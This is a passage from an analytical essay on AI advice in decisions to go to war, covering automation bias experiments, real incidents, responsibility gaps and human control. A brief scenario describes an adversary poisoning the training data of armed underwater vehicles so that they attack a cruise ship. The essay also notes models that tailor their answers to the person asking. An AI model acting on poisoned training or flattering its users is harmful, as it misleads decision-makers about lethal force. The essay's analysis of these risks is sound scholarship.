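Automation bias is therefore deference beyond what a system's accuracy justifies. The example also assumes there is a correct answer. Nobody can be 90 per cent accurate about whether a province is worth ten thousand lives, so a system's good record on ships is no reason to defer to it on that question.

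### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 US Army cadets at West Point take advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right about half the time.

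In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent. These figures understate how readily both groups followed wrong advice, because they seem to count every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Looking only at the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent.

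Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite fault, "algorithm aversion", which in this test means failing to follow correct advice. They put it at 45 per cent for the public and 44 per cent for the cadets, and conclude that people refuse good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion seems doubtful. The advice was correct in only about half the rounds, so 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that people refused about nine in ten pieces of good advice. More likely, the figure includes many people who already had the right answer and didn't need to change it.

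Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the cadets' advantage may not come from their military training. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, and someone who can't do a task has good reason to take advice on it. But the difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. The cadets also rightly paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but about as often for the AI as for the human.

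The public group came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults by Horowitz and Kahn, in which people who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much. Many ministers probably have about the same level of knowledge.

### Trusting one's own eyes

Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets twelve clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The cadets had to click to shoot if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those an AI vision system produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Surprisingly, neither the right labels nor the wrong ones made a significant difference to how often the cadets chose correctly. The cadets knew that the labels might be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes instead.

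The experiment shows that people can ignore a machine and still judge badly. In one set of clips, the cadets did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and the only possible mistake with a camera was to shoot a harmless person. An accurate label could have prevented some of those mistakes but apparently didn't. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the labels.

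Other experiments have found heavy deference. People trying to identify threats under uncertainty reversed their decisions in most cases when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Much of the difference may come from how much people can check for themselves. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the Australians could watch the man. Ministers can't see an enemy's mobilisation from the cabinet room, so they will probably rely on advice more than the cadets did, whether from a machine or a general.

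### Black Box Warfare

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, describes a test much closer to real military work. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used for targeting and ran two experiments with it. The 2,015 participants were all Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers looked for automation bias but found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

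Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers supplied the information than when the system did. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky, who teaches law at Haifa, complains that legal and ethical writers have little evidence that soldiers rubber-stamp a machine's advice, but have repeated the claim until it has nearly become conventional wisdom.

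The complaint is fair, but the result is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because it compares one source of advice with another. Soldiers who ought to reject half of all recommendations might approve 90 per cent of those from human officers and 80 per cent of those from software. They would be averse to the software and still approve far too many of its strikes.

The effect of explanations is also hard to interpret. An explanation improves judgment if it helps people reject bad recommendations, but a persuasive one can also lead them to accept bad recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding. Participants in experiments also don't face the pressure of a commander waiting for the next target.

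### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved and the rules that governed it. Officers rated their trust in each version of the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

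Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in AI the most. Average trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were at the highest level, in the thousands. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also preferred systems that shared control with a person (0.68) to fully autonomous ones (0.59), and trusted AI more when international rules covered it. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no measurable difference. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, however good it was.

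Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology in a war that had already started. Nobody asked them whether to start a war or gave them advice to accept or reject. Lushenko argues that attitudes at one level of war probably carry over to the others, and invites sceptics to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Stated trust is also a poor guide to behaviour, since an officer who distrusts AI in a questionnaire may still rely on it when tired. The survey counts against the idea that senior officers are naive enthusiasts, but it can't show whether their trust was justified. No evidence could correct the attitude of an officer who would distrust AI however good it became.

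### Time, options and opacity

Even people with no bias towards machines will judge badly if they have no time. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to secure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some deadlines are real, such as the flight time of a missile, but a recommendation that arrives in seconds can also create an unnecessary one. Ministers may start to see an hour of discussion as dithering, especially if they believe the enemy has the same software.

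Software can also narrow a choice before anyone makes it, most obviously by leaving options out. This happened when American officers planning for the Pacific adopted a machine's plan before they had thought about the problem themselves. Missing options are hard to notice without another source, and the West Point experiment could not test for errors of omission.

Shereshevsky describes a less obvious way for AI to shape decisions, which is by multiplying options of one kind. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many such targets alone, partly because they couldn't find them all. In Shereshevsky's example, a human staff identifies 100 targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 in a day, more than 180 times the rate. Destruction could then grow enormously without anyone breaking the law. Shereshevsky presents this as theory,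 and concedes that nobody knows whether states that hate each other would destroy much less without the software. Similarly, if a cabinet's ministers get fifty new strike options every morning and one page about negotiations, they may keep choosing strikes without ever deciding against talks.

Opacity makes all of this harder to correct, because ministers can't weigh advice properly if they can't find out what it is based on. Erskine and Miller think fluent language models add to the problem, because people who believe a system seeks the truth and reflects on its advice won't be prepared when it doesn't. The experiments with robot advisers give this limited support. Making the robot seem more human increased trust only modestly, and people's deference was more closely tied to how intelligent they thought it was. If that pattern holds, deference will probably grow as models become more capable,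 even among leaders who never mistake them for people.

### Moral deskilling

All these effects can occur the first time somebody uses a system. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor described a slower one, moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgments because they lack practice. Dobos and colleagues describe moral judgment as the skill of noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it, reaching a conclusion and acting on it. On their account, someone who seldom does this will get worse at it.

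Ringquist and Thompson apply the idea to commanders' practical wisdom. They point out that deferring is also a habit, so an officer who accepts a machine's recommendation every day trains herself to accept recommendations. This can happen even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than she would. They don't conclude that officers should avoid AI, because someone who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

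The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on analogy with other skills. None of the experiments described here followed anyone for longer than a session, so they did not measure the effects of five years of AI advice.

Heads of government decide on war so rarely that they have little practice to lose by relying on machines. Whatever skill they bring to the decision comes from other work, such as settling strikes and negotiating with allies, and they would lose it only if they gave much of that work to machines as well. Their advisers are a bigger worry. A young analyst who used to read raw reports and write her own assessment may now spend her time editing a machine's draft. In twenty years she may be the national security adviser, whom the president relies on to notice when the machine is wrong.

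AI could also strengthen human judgment. The title of Vallor's paper includes "upskilling" as well as "deskilling", and a minister could use a model to rehearse a hundred invented crises, far more practice than any leader has had. She would learn from them only if she made her own decision before looking at the model's answer.

### Lavender, Minab and the Chinese ship

In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) discusses three recent cases in which people may have trusted AI too much. People outside the armed forces know much more about some of these cases than others.

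Accounts agree that Israel used Lavender in Gaza but conflict on how. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, although the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, according to Sharma in the *Journal of Defence Studies*. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that soldiers had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

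*+972* places the failure with junior officers who deferred to a machine, while Kahn and colleagues place it with senior officers, who made the important choice when they set the rules. The second account fits an NZ Herald article on software that estimated how many civilians a strike might harm. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military said that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, put it at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member in the Gaza war. The military says its assessments follow the law. If the testimony is accurate, the software predicted the harm and people made the judgment, in the economist's sense, about how much to accept. Closer human attention to each recommendation would not have changed that judgment.

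On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated data was the likely cause, according to Keating, but Maven's role is still in question. Palantir has since changed the system to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. None of this shows that an officer deferred to a machine against better evidence. Old information has also caused disasters without AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. AI may have mattered in Minab mainly by speeding up the strikes, since a force that hits 1,000 targets in a day has little time to recheck each one.

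The most relevant case for decisions to go to war involves a Chinese ship. CNN reported on September 18, 2026 that the US military had prepared to board the ship in the Middle East during the Iran war because it believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. That belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

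This account rests on unnamed sources and leaves unclear how the analyst used AI and how the mistake was discovered. It is too early to call the incident a textbook example of automation bias, as Keating does. The system may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have asked a careless question and misread a reasonable answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder for anyone to see where their data came from.

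If the report is right, the case also shows how AI can affect a decision about force even when no leader has consulted it. The commanders who sent the aircraft may well have thought they were relying on a human analyst. A rule against AI in the cabinet room would not have helped, because the mistake entered the process several levels lower.

### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

People who want a human in the loop often have Stanislav Petrov in mind. In September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer indicated that American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. He later said that he thought a real first strike would involve far more than the five missiles indicated, and that he knew the system was new.

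Such doubt can be reasonable even when a system is good. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without one. Over 100,000 days it will give about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any particular alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack that day to 1 in 100, an alarm from the same system has a 91 per cent chance of being real.

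How much to trust the alarm therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, which the sensors can't measure. The computer did not factor in that likelihood, but Petrov had a view about it. A modern system might well take the political situation into account. An officer who then discounted its alarm because an attack seemed unlikely would be counting the same consideration twice.

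Petrov is famous partly because he was right. Five years later, the crew of the *Vincennes* also rejected their computer's assessment when they shot down the Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise. So being ready to overrule machines is not always good. It helped in Petrov's case because he knew something relevant that the computer had not used.

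### Help for tired and angry leaders

The crew of the *Vincennes* were frightened and in a hurry, as cabinets sometimes are. The philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI could help in these conditions by supporting the intuition of the senior commanders who advise a government on whether to fight. Vold proposes three uses. Software could compare and rank many possible courses of action, so that a staff short of time works only on the promising ones. It could also draw diagrams and run simulations that help commanders picture the situation. Finally, wearable devices could warn people when they are too tired to think clearly. Advisers can be short of sleep in a crisis, as they visibly were in the White House Situation Room on the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

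The ranking is the riskiest of the three, because it depends on some standard for what makes one plan better than another, and a tired staff may adopt that standard along with the list. Vold answers that commanders would treat the ranking as one more piece of evidence. That is the right way to use it, but people with automation bias fail to do so. The warning about fatigue is much safer, because a general who is told he has slept three hours must still decide for himself what to do about the enemy. Its main danger is that the data would be valuable to the enemy. Vold doesn't recommend any of these systems outright, and accepts that the risks may outweigh the benefits.

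Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler's idea of combining machine analysis with human empathy addresses a different weakness. Leaders in a crisis easily mistake an enemy's fear for aggression and forget how threatening their own moves look to the other side. A system could describe, without anger, how the enemy probably sees the crisis. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, did this for President Kennedy in October 1962. He argued that Khrushchev would take the missiles out of Cuba if he could say that he had saved the island from invasion. Few cabinets have anyone like Thompson, and a machine, unlike an official, has no career to lose by contradicting an angry president.

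AI is a less certain cure for groupthink, the habit in close groups of suppressing doubts for the sake of agreement. It can raise an objection that nobody else wants to raise. But models tend to adapt their answers to the person asking, and several ministries may use the same model. Suppose the foreign ministry, the intelligence service and the defence staff each send the cabinet an assessment with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in 1,000. If all three rely on the same model and share its mistakes, that rises to one time in ten, yet the cabinet would see three agreeing reports in either case.

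### When advice replaces judgment

How often people follow a machine's advice is therefore a poor measure of whether they are still using their own judgment. A minister who accepts 95 per cent of a system's forecasts may be right to do so if the forecasts are correct that often, and one who rejects half of them may be guessing. A better measure is what a minister could have contributed to the decision if the advice had been wrong.

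A cabinet is in a good position if it discusses what it wants, and what it would give up to get it, before it sees any recommendation. It then asks for forecasts, hears from at least one person who reached a view without the system, and has time to ask where a surprising claim came from. Someone who asked which report had mentioned nuclear components might have kept the aircraft on the ground. A cabinet that works this way can accept nearly every forecast and still make the decision itself, because it must still judge how much each outcome matters.

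A cabinet is in a bad position if it first learns of a crisis from a machine's ranked list of options, with ten minutes to choose and no other source of information. If it approves the top option, it also accepts the value judgments behind the ranking, probably without knowing that there were any. The machine has then replaced the cabinet's judgment, even though every minister was in the loop. The machine may have chosen well, in which case any objection has to rest on the moral argument about what a government owes its citizens.

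Bad advice from people can have the same effect, and cabinets followed their generals into foolish wars long before they had computers. But ministers usually have some idea which generals always favor attacking. They will need to know their software's tendencies equally well, and they are more likely to learn them from exercises with deliberately planted errors than from a war.

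## Responsibility: who answers for a choice made with a machine

Suppose a government attacks its neighbour because its software mistook an annual military exercise for preparations to invade, and 4,000 people die before a ceasefire. An inquiry finds that the developers tested the system carefully, that officials used it as intended and that the president believed its warning in good faith. The public will want to know who is responsible, but people can mean different things by "responsible".

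### Blame and answerability

Anything that helped bring the war about is causally responsible for it, including the software and perhaps the clouds that hid the exercise from a satellite. Legal responsibility is liability under a body of law, and both people and states can bear it. Moral responsibility is harder to define. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, identifies two things people mean by it. One is that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, which philosophers often call answerability. The other is that she is a fitting target for attitudes such as resentment, censure, gratitude or praise. When the outcome is bad, this means she is open to blame.

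A person can be answerable without being to blame. If the president had excellent evidence but was unlucky, she may deserve no blame, but she, unlike the cloud, still owes the families of the dead an account of why she gave the order.

### The argument for a gap

Societies have a settled way of dividing responsibility for ordinary machines. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The general argument is:

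1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things a learning machine does.
3. So it is not just to hold anyone responsible for those things.

Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give such machines up, and expects the responsibility gap to widen as people depend on them more.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. A human who did this would be a war criminal. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army about the system's limits, or if it has learned to make choices they could not foresee. The officer who sent it into battle did not control what it chose. Punishing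 the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that matters morally, and Sparrow doubts that any machine ever will. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to answer for what they do.

The argument so far is a conceptual one about who can be responsible. Sparrow adds the moral premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks we owe an enemy at least that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that the enemy's relatives are entitled to know who made that decision and why.

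The premise about control is the weakest part of both arguments. Someone who can't predict a particular mistake may still know roughly how often mistakes will happen. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would frighten more healthy people. They could not know which people, but they chose which kind of mistake it would make more often and could explain why. A government makes the same kind of choice when it sets the alarm threshold of an early-warning system.

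### Closing the gap or living with it

Armies can reply to Sparrow that commanders answer for whatever they deploy. Shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who ordered the barrage is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely inaccurate, but thinks it unfair to punish an officer for something a machine really chose.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler defends the armies' view with an example from the US Navy. If a ship's crew negligently causes a collision while the captain is asleep, the captain loses her command, because authority carries liability. He concludes that any accountability gap comes from a deliberate or negligent choice by an institution, not from the technology.

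The example supports a weaker conclusion. Filler explains that navies remove captains who fail to build crews that can act responsibly without supervision, so the captain was at fault for something she did or neglected earlier. If she had trained her crew well and the ship had hit an uncharted rock, she would still have to explain herself to a board of inquiry, but it would be unfair to blame her. A commander's duty to answer, unlike blame, doesn't depend on fault. Sparrow's complaint about unfairness is therefore a good objection to punishing blameless officers, but not to making them answer.

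Another reply is that several people can share responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already divides responsibility this way. For AI, Filler proposes that developers answer for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use the system in a particular situation, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the rules that govern it.

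When responsibility is shared, the shares may not add up to much. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, warns that responsibility diffuses across designers, operators and policymakers. In the mistaken war, the developers disclosed a small rate of false alarms, a defence official judged that rate acceptable, and the president acted on an alarm. If they all behaved reasonably, there is no blame to divide among them. Dividing answerability works much better, because each of them can explain a different choice, and the bereaved may learn most of what happened from their combined explanations.

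People can also accept responsibility in advance. Sienknecht (2025), in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, agrees that a responsibility gap can open in decisions to use force, because AI systems are opaque and many people contribute to what they do. Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which an actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor or a machine. Official bodies that oversee AI would take on this role. Proxy responsibility can guarantee that someone answers for a decision, for example by explaining it, compensating the victims or resigning. But agreeing to answer for a decision doesn't make that person guilty of it, just as a mother who offers to go to prison in place of her son has not committed his crime.

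The remaining option is to tolerate a gap in responsibility, as societies already do with accidents. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Suppose AI advice cut the number of mistaken wars in a century from ten to five, but nobody deserved blame for two of the remaining five. The people who would have died in the five avoided wars seem to have a much stronger claim than those who want someone to blame. Filler similarly says that a commander who refuses a system that would spare civilians does not keep her hands clean.

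Sparrow accepts occasional accidents but not weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He also argues that if no one can identify the people responsible for war crimes, no one can prosecute them, with disastrous effects on how people fight. If leaders likewise took less care because they expected no blame, the number of mistaken wars might not fall. The argument for tolerating a responsibility gap therefore requires evidence that harm falls even after counting the effects of any carelessness the gap encourages, and nobody has that evidence for decisions to go to war.

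### When a leader signs the order

The aircraft in Sparrow's example chooses its own victims, whereas a president who reads a forecast and signs an order for war has made the choice herself. It is hard to see how nobody could be answerable for that choice, since parliament knows whom to question. The president may answer poorly, but she would then be failing to meet a responsibility she still has.

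Blame is less straightforward. Sparrow thinks a version of his problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer displays other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If the computer is wrong, we probably can't blame the pilot for firing. A president depends on advice in much the same way, but usually has more time and more power to demand a second opinion.

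Leaders have always depended on intelligence they could not check, but AI may change who can be blamed when that intelligence is false. If a human analyst invents a report of an enemy mobilisation and deceives the president, most of the blame belongs to the analyst. If a language model produces the same false report, and nobody was careless in building, choosing or using it, the president is no more to blame than before, and nobody bears the blame that the analyst would have borne. This gap is real but narrow, because in a project as large as a national warning system, an inquiry is likely to find somebody who skipped a test or ignored a warning and can be held responsible.

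A more common problem may be that nobody can establish whether the decision was a mistake. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, point out that when a pre-emptive strike rests on a machine's reading of troop movements, it is nearly impossible to prove the machine wrong, because the attack it predicted can no longer happen. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, adds that even a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Some claims do get tested, as when inspectors searched Iraq for stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion and found none. But without such evidence, a leader can always say that waiting would have been worse, whether a machine or a general advised her.

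Automated self-defence comes much closer to Sparrow's case. A president can explain why she deployed the system, but she had no reasons of her own for the war it started. If the bereaved are entitled to an answer to "Why did you attack us?", she can at best explain how the attack happened. Leaders knowingly create this gap in answerability when they let a machine respond without their approval.

### Moral insulation

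Even where no responsibility gap exists, leaders may find it convenient to believe in one. Erskine and Miller fear that people who overrate a machine's abilities will treat it as an agent that can bear responsibility, and so let leaders "off the moral hook". Filler calls the same temptation "moral insulation". He compares AI to a car wash and says that layers of calculation, confidence scores and official checks let leaders experience violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned".

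He sees two dangers in decisions to start a war. When a system predicts an imminent attack with high confidence, a leader may feel that it has compelled her to strike first, although she has as much authority as before. The forecast may also make a pre-emptive war look like ordinary risk management, because it reduces many possible futures to a single number. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, similarly warn that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement.

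Filler also thinks that uncertainty has historically encouraged restraint, and that confident forecasts may weaken that restraint. This is doubtful as a general rule, because leaders who don't know what an enemy intends sometimes attack out of fear of the worst. An accurate forecast that no attack was coming could prevent such a war.

The rest of the worry is a plausible but mostly untested prediction about how leaders will feel and behave. Voters might also judge a president more harshly for trusting a computer than for trusting a general. And leaders can already disown a choice without AI by blaming their intelligence services, their allies or the previous government.

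Software makes an unusually convenient scapegoat because it has no career to defend, whereas officials who are blamed unfairly can resign and give their side to a newspaper. However, a system may keep a record of its output to the president, including the caveats she ignored. Filler points out that such a record can give an inquiry the evidence it needs to hold a commander to account. But he distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. A complete record is of little use if it is secret, or if nobody with the power to question the president reads it.

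Blame can also move down the hierarchy. Filler warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance of how a system worked, leaving operators to take the blame even if they had no practical chance to intervene. This would be unfair in a different way from Sparrow's gap, because someone would be held to account but it would be the wrong person.

### Responsibility to other people

Filler's captain answers to the navy, but Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks responsibility is owed above all to the people an action affects. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), she traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return. On her account, being responsible means standing in a relation to other people, treating them as human beings rather than data points, and being ready to answer them.

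The history of a word can't settle what responsibility is, but the idea is attractive because it explains why a technical report on a software fault would leave the families in the neighbouring country dissatisfied, even if it were true. They want someone to answer them, but the report is addressed to auditors. The idea also explains why naming an official on a form is not enough if that official never has to face anyone the war has harmed.

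Schwarz mainly objects to the effort to make military AI "responsible" through design standards, requirements for each stage of a system's life, and compliance with international humanitarian law. She considers this work important, but thinks it replaces a moral question with a technical one, because not everything lawful is ethical. A government could satisfy every legal test for every strike and still be fighting a war it should have ended. She would rather people asked whether their current actions are likely to lead to a more violent future. She had already complained in *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" as AI becomes part of the infrastructure of armed forces.

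Schwarz's criticism is right about the limits of legal compliance, but it can make law look less valuable than it is. Few leaders have felt much need to answer the enemy's widows, and a legal claim is one of the few ways a widow might force a government to respond. Answering the question Schwarz prefers also takes some forecasting, so a machine might give useful advice on it. Her account shows that leaders can't meet their own obligation by pointing to a machine. Showing that a machine could never be answerable to people in this way would take a further conceptual argument about what machines are.

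### Justifying a war in public

A state that goes to war has to answer to several audiences. Its citizens will pay for the war, and some will die in it. Other states must decide whether to help, stay neutral or impose sanctions. The UN Charter also requires states to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The people under attack have the most obvious claim to an explanation, though governments seldom address them.

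These audiences all need reasons they can examine and dispute. An opaque recommendation gives them only a conclusion and perhaps a number. If a president tells the Security Council that her system estimated an 87 per cent chance of invasion, no other government can tell whether the system detected a real mobilisation or wrongly classified an exercise as one. The number also does not show that war was the last resort or that the expected harm was proportionate.

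A system that predicts invasions lacks the kind of record that lets people trust a smoke alarm without knowing how it works. Smoke alarms have been through countless fires and false alarms. A good record may be a reason to believe a system's predictions, but a rival government would have to take the attacker's word for whatever record there was.

A better objection is that states have always gone to war on secret intelligence. In October 1962, the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He did not have to explain how the analysts had recognised them, because other people could study the pictures. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented evidence against Iraq to the same council. Much of it was wrong, but he had made specific claims that other people could test, and he later called the speech a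 blot on his record.

How a government discovers a threat may matter less than what it can show afterwards. If software finds a missile site among a million images and the government publishes the image, it matters little that the software is opaque. The opacity is a serious problem when a recommendation rests on a pattern that nobody can translate into evidence. A language model could write an eloquent justification for a war, but the justification would contain a president's reasons only if she accepted them herself.

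### Three ways to start a war by mistake

When a machine starts a war by mistake, an explanation is urgent because the victim may be about to shoot back. Ashley Deeks developed three scenarios, all involving armed underwater vehicles that states deploy for self-defense.

In one case, the system is flawed. Two foreign warships pass lawfully through a state's coastal waters, and the state's vehicles misidentify them as attackers and sink them. The cause might be poor training data, weak testing or an oversensitive threshold, and the developers may never find out which.

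In another, a hostile state secretly poisons the vehicles' training data. The vehicles then mistake a cruise ship for a warship about to attack. The ship is registered in a third country and carries 1,000 passengers. The vehicles fire at it and at a naval centre on that country's territory.

In the last scenario, two states' vehicles fight without any fault or sabotage, each machine doing what its makers trained it to do. The first state's vehicles approach the second's and use sonar to study them. The second state's vehicles have learned to jam sonar, and they do so. The first state's vehicles have learned to treat jamming as hostile, so they fire warning shots. The second state's vehicles answer any shot with missiles, and they sink the first state's vehicles.

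Whether a state is liable for a mistaken attack depends on how much care the law requires, which is unsettled. Under strict liability, any mistaken attack breaks the law, however careful the state was. A more lenient standard excuses an honest mistake that a reasonable state could have made. States have shown some support for the lenient standard. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a factual mistake might not make it legally responsible, and Britain, France, Brazil and several others seemed to agree. Deeks tentatively concludes that the lenient standard applies.

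By that standard, the state with the flawed system might escape liability if it could prove that it had trained and tested the vehicles properly, though it might still owe compensation. If the poisoned system was corrupted before its final tests, a reasonable state would probably have discovered the problem. If it was corrupted later despite good security, the state has a better defence, and the saboteur may be liable for consequences it could foresee. In the last scenario, Deeks thinks both states probably acted unreasonably, because so many states now operate such vehicles that they should have expected an encounter.

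A government might instead plead *force majeure*, a legal excuse for events beyond a state's control. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, considers a weapon that malfunctions and attacks everyone after a government deploys it to save lives. But a state can't use this excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it accepted the risk. A state that sends armed learning machines to sea has arguably done both. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines whether the UN Charter's ban on force depends on a state's intent. If it doesn't, a state could break the ban by accident.

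Deeks would like governments to meet a stricter standard, an "abundance of caution". Under it, they would demand very high confidence in a system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against the kind of machine an enemy might use. This seems reasonable given the harm a mistake could do, although the states most likely to deploy such vehicles have the least interest in a rule that makes them liable.

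Under this kind of liability, a state can owe compensation even when nobody deserves blame. The money comes from taxpayers who may never have heard of the vehicles, and paying it doesn't explain why the sailors died. A prompt explanation may do more good. Deeks points out that if the country whose cruise ship was hit believes the report of poisoning, it has no need to strike back. To be believed, the other government may have to hand over technical evidence about its own weapons within hours. If it can't explain what its machine did, an unwanted war may follow.

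### Between the developer and the leader

Developers build a system and leaders use it, but other people, whom Müller and colleagues call integrators, have to make it work inside a government. They include project managers, lawyers, security specialists and experts on how people use machines. They help specify what the system should do, check how its output fits with other intelligence, train the users, and plan for shutting it down in an emergency. Müller and colleagues observe in a 2025 draft of their article that when something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

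Good technology can fail without the work of integrators. In 1942, Japanese forces reused a codeword for the island of Midway, which helped American codebreakers discover the plan to attack it. In 2025, senior American officials used the messaging app Signal to discuss an impending attack in Yemen. The app's encryption worked, but they accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had saved the wrong number under a contact's name. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have caught the problem. Perhaps they would have, but the officials should not have been using Signal for this, and integrators can't protect leaders who bypass official systems.

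AI is harder to integrate than encryption because leaders often don't know exactly what they want from it beyond good advice. The integrator therefore has to make choices that look like office design. Suppose the developers of the warning system wrote that its forecasts were unreliable during large exercises, but an integrator who had to fit the forecast onto a single screen kept the number and moved the caveat to an annex. An inquiry that examined only the developers and the president would find nobody at fault, because the developers gave a proper warning and the president read everything in front of her.

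The integrator in this case is partly to blame, and identifying her closes what looked like a responsibility gap. But her share of the blame is easy to overstate, since she may have been a junior official with a deadline and no authority to give the president a longer briefing. Although she can explain why the caveat was in the annex, only the president can explain why a forecast on one screen was enough reason to go to war.

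## Human control: what rules and institutions can secure

A routine office rule against showing a president a forecast without stating its known weaknesses might have prevented the mistake in the imaginary war. International commitments on military AI rarely cover such an early stage of a decision. Most require a person to be in charge when force is used, but leave governments free to decide how that person comes to believe force is necessary.

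### What states have promised

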